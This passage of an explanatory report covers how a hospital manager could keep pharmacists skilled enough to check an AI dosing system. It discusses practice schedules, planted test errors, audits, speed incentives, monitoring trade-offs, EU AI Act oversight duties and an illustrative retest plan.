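Moving a pharmacist from checking doses to advising patients gives them a rest from checking but no practice at setting doses, while moving them to a shift where staff choose the doses first gives them both. But rotation can also leave each person with little practice. If the hospital sets aside 200 doses a week for practice, four pharmacists would get 50 each, while 20 would get only ten.

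### Learning the task before getting the tool

Tsim and colleagues propose sorting a trainee's tasks by how much AI should do. They call some tasks "non-negotiable", meaning the trainee learns them from a human expert without AI. A task may be non-negotiable because it needs judgement that AI can't replicate, or because the trainee would miss too much learning by handing it over. The sorting would differ between trainees.

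Trainees probably shouldn't decide alone when to use AI. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students who examined virtual patients, in which at least 95% overestimated their own performance. A supervisor could give trainees the tool once they pass a test without it. This rule would be hard to enforce, since 85.5% of medical trainees in another survey that Tsim and colleagues cite already used AI tools. In the same survey, 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI.

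The proposal is untested, but the experiments on learning give some reason to protect early practice. In the logic-puzzle study, Wu and colleagues found that improvement was more closely linked to how much people reasoned for themselves than to how often they asked for help. But people who learn first can still follow bad advice. People who had correctly classified tissue images on their own copied an AI system's errors minutes later.

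### Planted errors and audits

A good system makes too few errors to show whether pharmacists are alert, so Ms King could plant some. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that someone who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. The software would have to stop every planted error from reaching a patient, even if the pharmacist approved it.

Researchers have used planted errors to measure how well physicians judge AI advice. Mitchell and colleagues do not show that planting errors at work keeps people alert. Planted errors should resemble the system's real ones. If every planted error were a dose ten times too high, pharmacists would learn to look for an extra zero and might miss a dangerous combination of drugs.

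Ms King could also track how often pharmacists disagree with the system. This rate is easy to measure but, like the agreement rate in the Utah pilot, hard to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for other signs of fading attention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They also propose a new measure of whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise.

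A more direct check is to have a second pharmacist re-examine a sample of past cases without knowing what the system or the first pharmacist decided. Ms King could then count the wrong doses that the first pharmacist accepted and the right ones they overruled.

### Time, penalties and surveillance

Practice won't help a pharmacist who has forty seconds to check each dose. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that reward speed or volume, and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the system's output is accepted. If a pharmacist's bonus depends on clearing prescriptions quickly, for example, someone else should check them.

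Overruling the system also has to be safe for the person who does it. Doctors who depart from NarxCare's advice can risk their licences, and Buijsman and colleagues expect arrangements like this to make deskilling worse. Ms King could ensure that objecting takes no more paperwork than approving. She could also judge each objection by what the pharmacist knew at the time, since a sensible objection can turn out to be mistaken.

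The monitoring can cause harm too. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. People may also change how they work just to score well. Pharmacists could leave a prescription open while doing something else if Ms King rewarded long reviews, or object to correct doses if she rewarded objections.

She could reduce these risks by giving each pharmacist's results only to that pharmacist and a trainer, and showing managers only the team's totals. She would need to make an exception if someone could no longer cover an outage safely. Pharmacists would have more reason to trust the arrangement if they helped write it.

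### What does EU law require?

Articles 4, 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, relate to these measures. Articles 14 and 26 apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or rank job applicants, and to some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles and rewrote Article 4.

| Article | Who has the duty | Main duty | Applies from |
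|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025; new wording from 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design systems that people can oversee effectively | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| 26(2) | Deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems | Give oversight to suitable people | Same dates as Article 14 |

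As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, Article 14 requires that the system allow its overseers to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its outputs, and intervene or disregard those outputs.

Article 26(2) requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. This covers much of what Dr Adams and Dr Clark lacked. But IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart that makes Dr Davis responsible for diagnoses doesn't show whether she can still make them.

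Article 4 has become weaker. It used to require organisations to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy", according to Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Union said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a particular burden on smaller ones. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* defines AI literacy as understanding AI and its risks, so a pharmacist could have plenty of it and still be unable to set a dose.

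None of the three articles expressly requires people to maintain their professional skills over time. The better reading seems to be that Article 26(2) does so indirectly, because an overseer who has lost the necessary competence no longer meets its requirement. But the article sets no test, interval or minimum amount of practice, and it doesn't specify whether competence includes being able to do the task without the system. The amended Act calls for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could settle this.

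These duties will not apply to some systems for years. If a high-risk system is already in use when the rules start to apply, they cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For regulated products, the Commission can also limit Article 14 where other EU law gives equal protection. Countries can still protect workers more strongly when employers use AI, so a national law or collective agreement could restrict how Ms King uses her monitoring data.

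### A schedule for one hospital team

Ms King could combine several of these measures. The numbers below are illustrative, and apply to each pharmacist unless the table says otherwise.

| What the pharmacists do | How often | What Ms King measures | What triggers a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set ten real doses before seeing the system's answer | Every week | Wrong first answers over 12 weeks | 12 or more out of 120 |
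| Check doses that include planted errors | 20 errors over 12 weeks | Errors caught | 12 or fewer out of 20 |
| Handle a simulated outage with some unfamiliar cases | Twice a year | Wrong doses and time taken | Any error that could have caused serious harm |
| Re-examine a sample of colleagues' decisions | Every month | Wrong doses accepted and right doses overruled, across the team | A clear rise in either |

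The limits are based on the earlier example, in which practised pharmacists got 5% of doses wrong on their own and caught 80% of the system's errors. In 120 doses, a practised pharmacist would make about six mistakes, and an out-of-practice one, who gets 15% wrong, about 18. With the limit at 12 mistakes, a practised pharmacist would be sent for a retest through bad luck only about 2% of the time, while an out-of-practice one would be sent about 95% of the time. A practised pharmacist would catch about 16 of the 20 planted errors, and would catch 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time.

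A real hospital should set its limits from its own results, preferably those from before the system arrives. It should also keep the cases similar from one period to the next and record how long people spend on them, which would avoid two weaknesses that Margondai and colleagues list in the Polish colonoscopy study. A senior pharmacist should decide which first answers were wrong, because the system's answer isn't always right.

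The retest would use similar cases, with plenty of time and no recommendation from the system. A pharmacist who failed would take a refresher course, set doses under supervision, and not cover an outage alone until they passed. If a pharmacist passed the retest, skill probably wasn't the problem, so Ms King should change the shifts or rules instead. Six months later, she should again test everyone who took the course, in case the improvement had faded.

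If setting a dose takes five minutes, the weekly practice would take each pharmacist 50 minutes. A group of hospitals could find out whether the practice is worth the time by adapting a study design from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. The group would introduce the system to its pharmacies in random order, and separately choose at random which teams followed the practice schedule. If the teams without the schedule stayed just as good at setting doses, the group could drop the weekly practice and keep testing.
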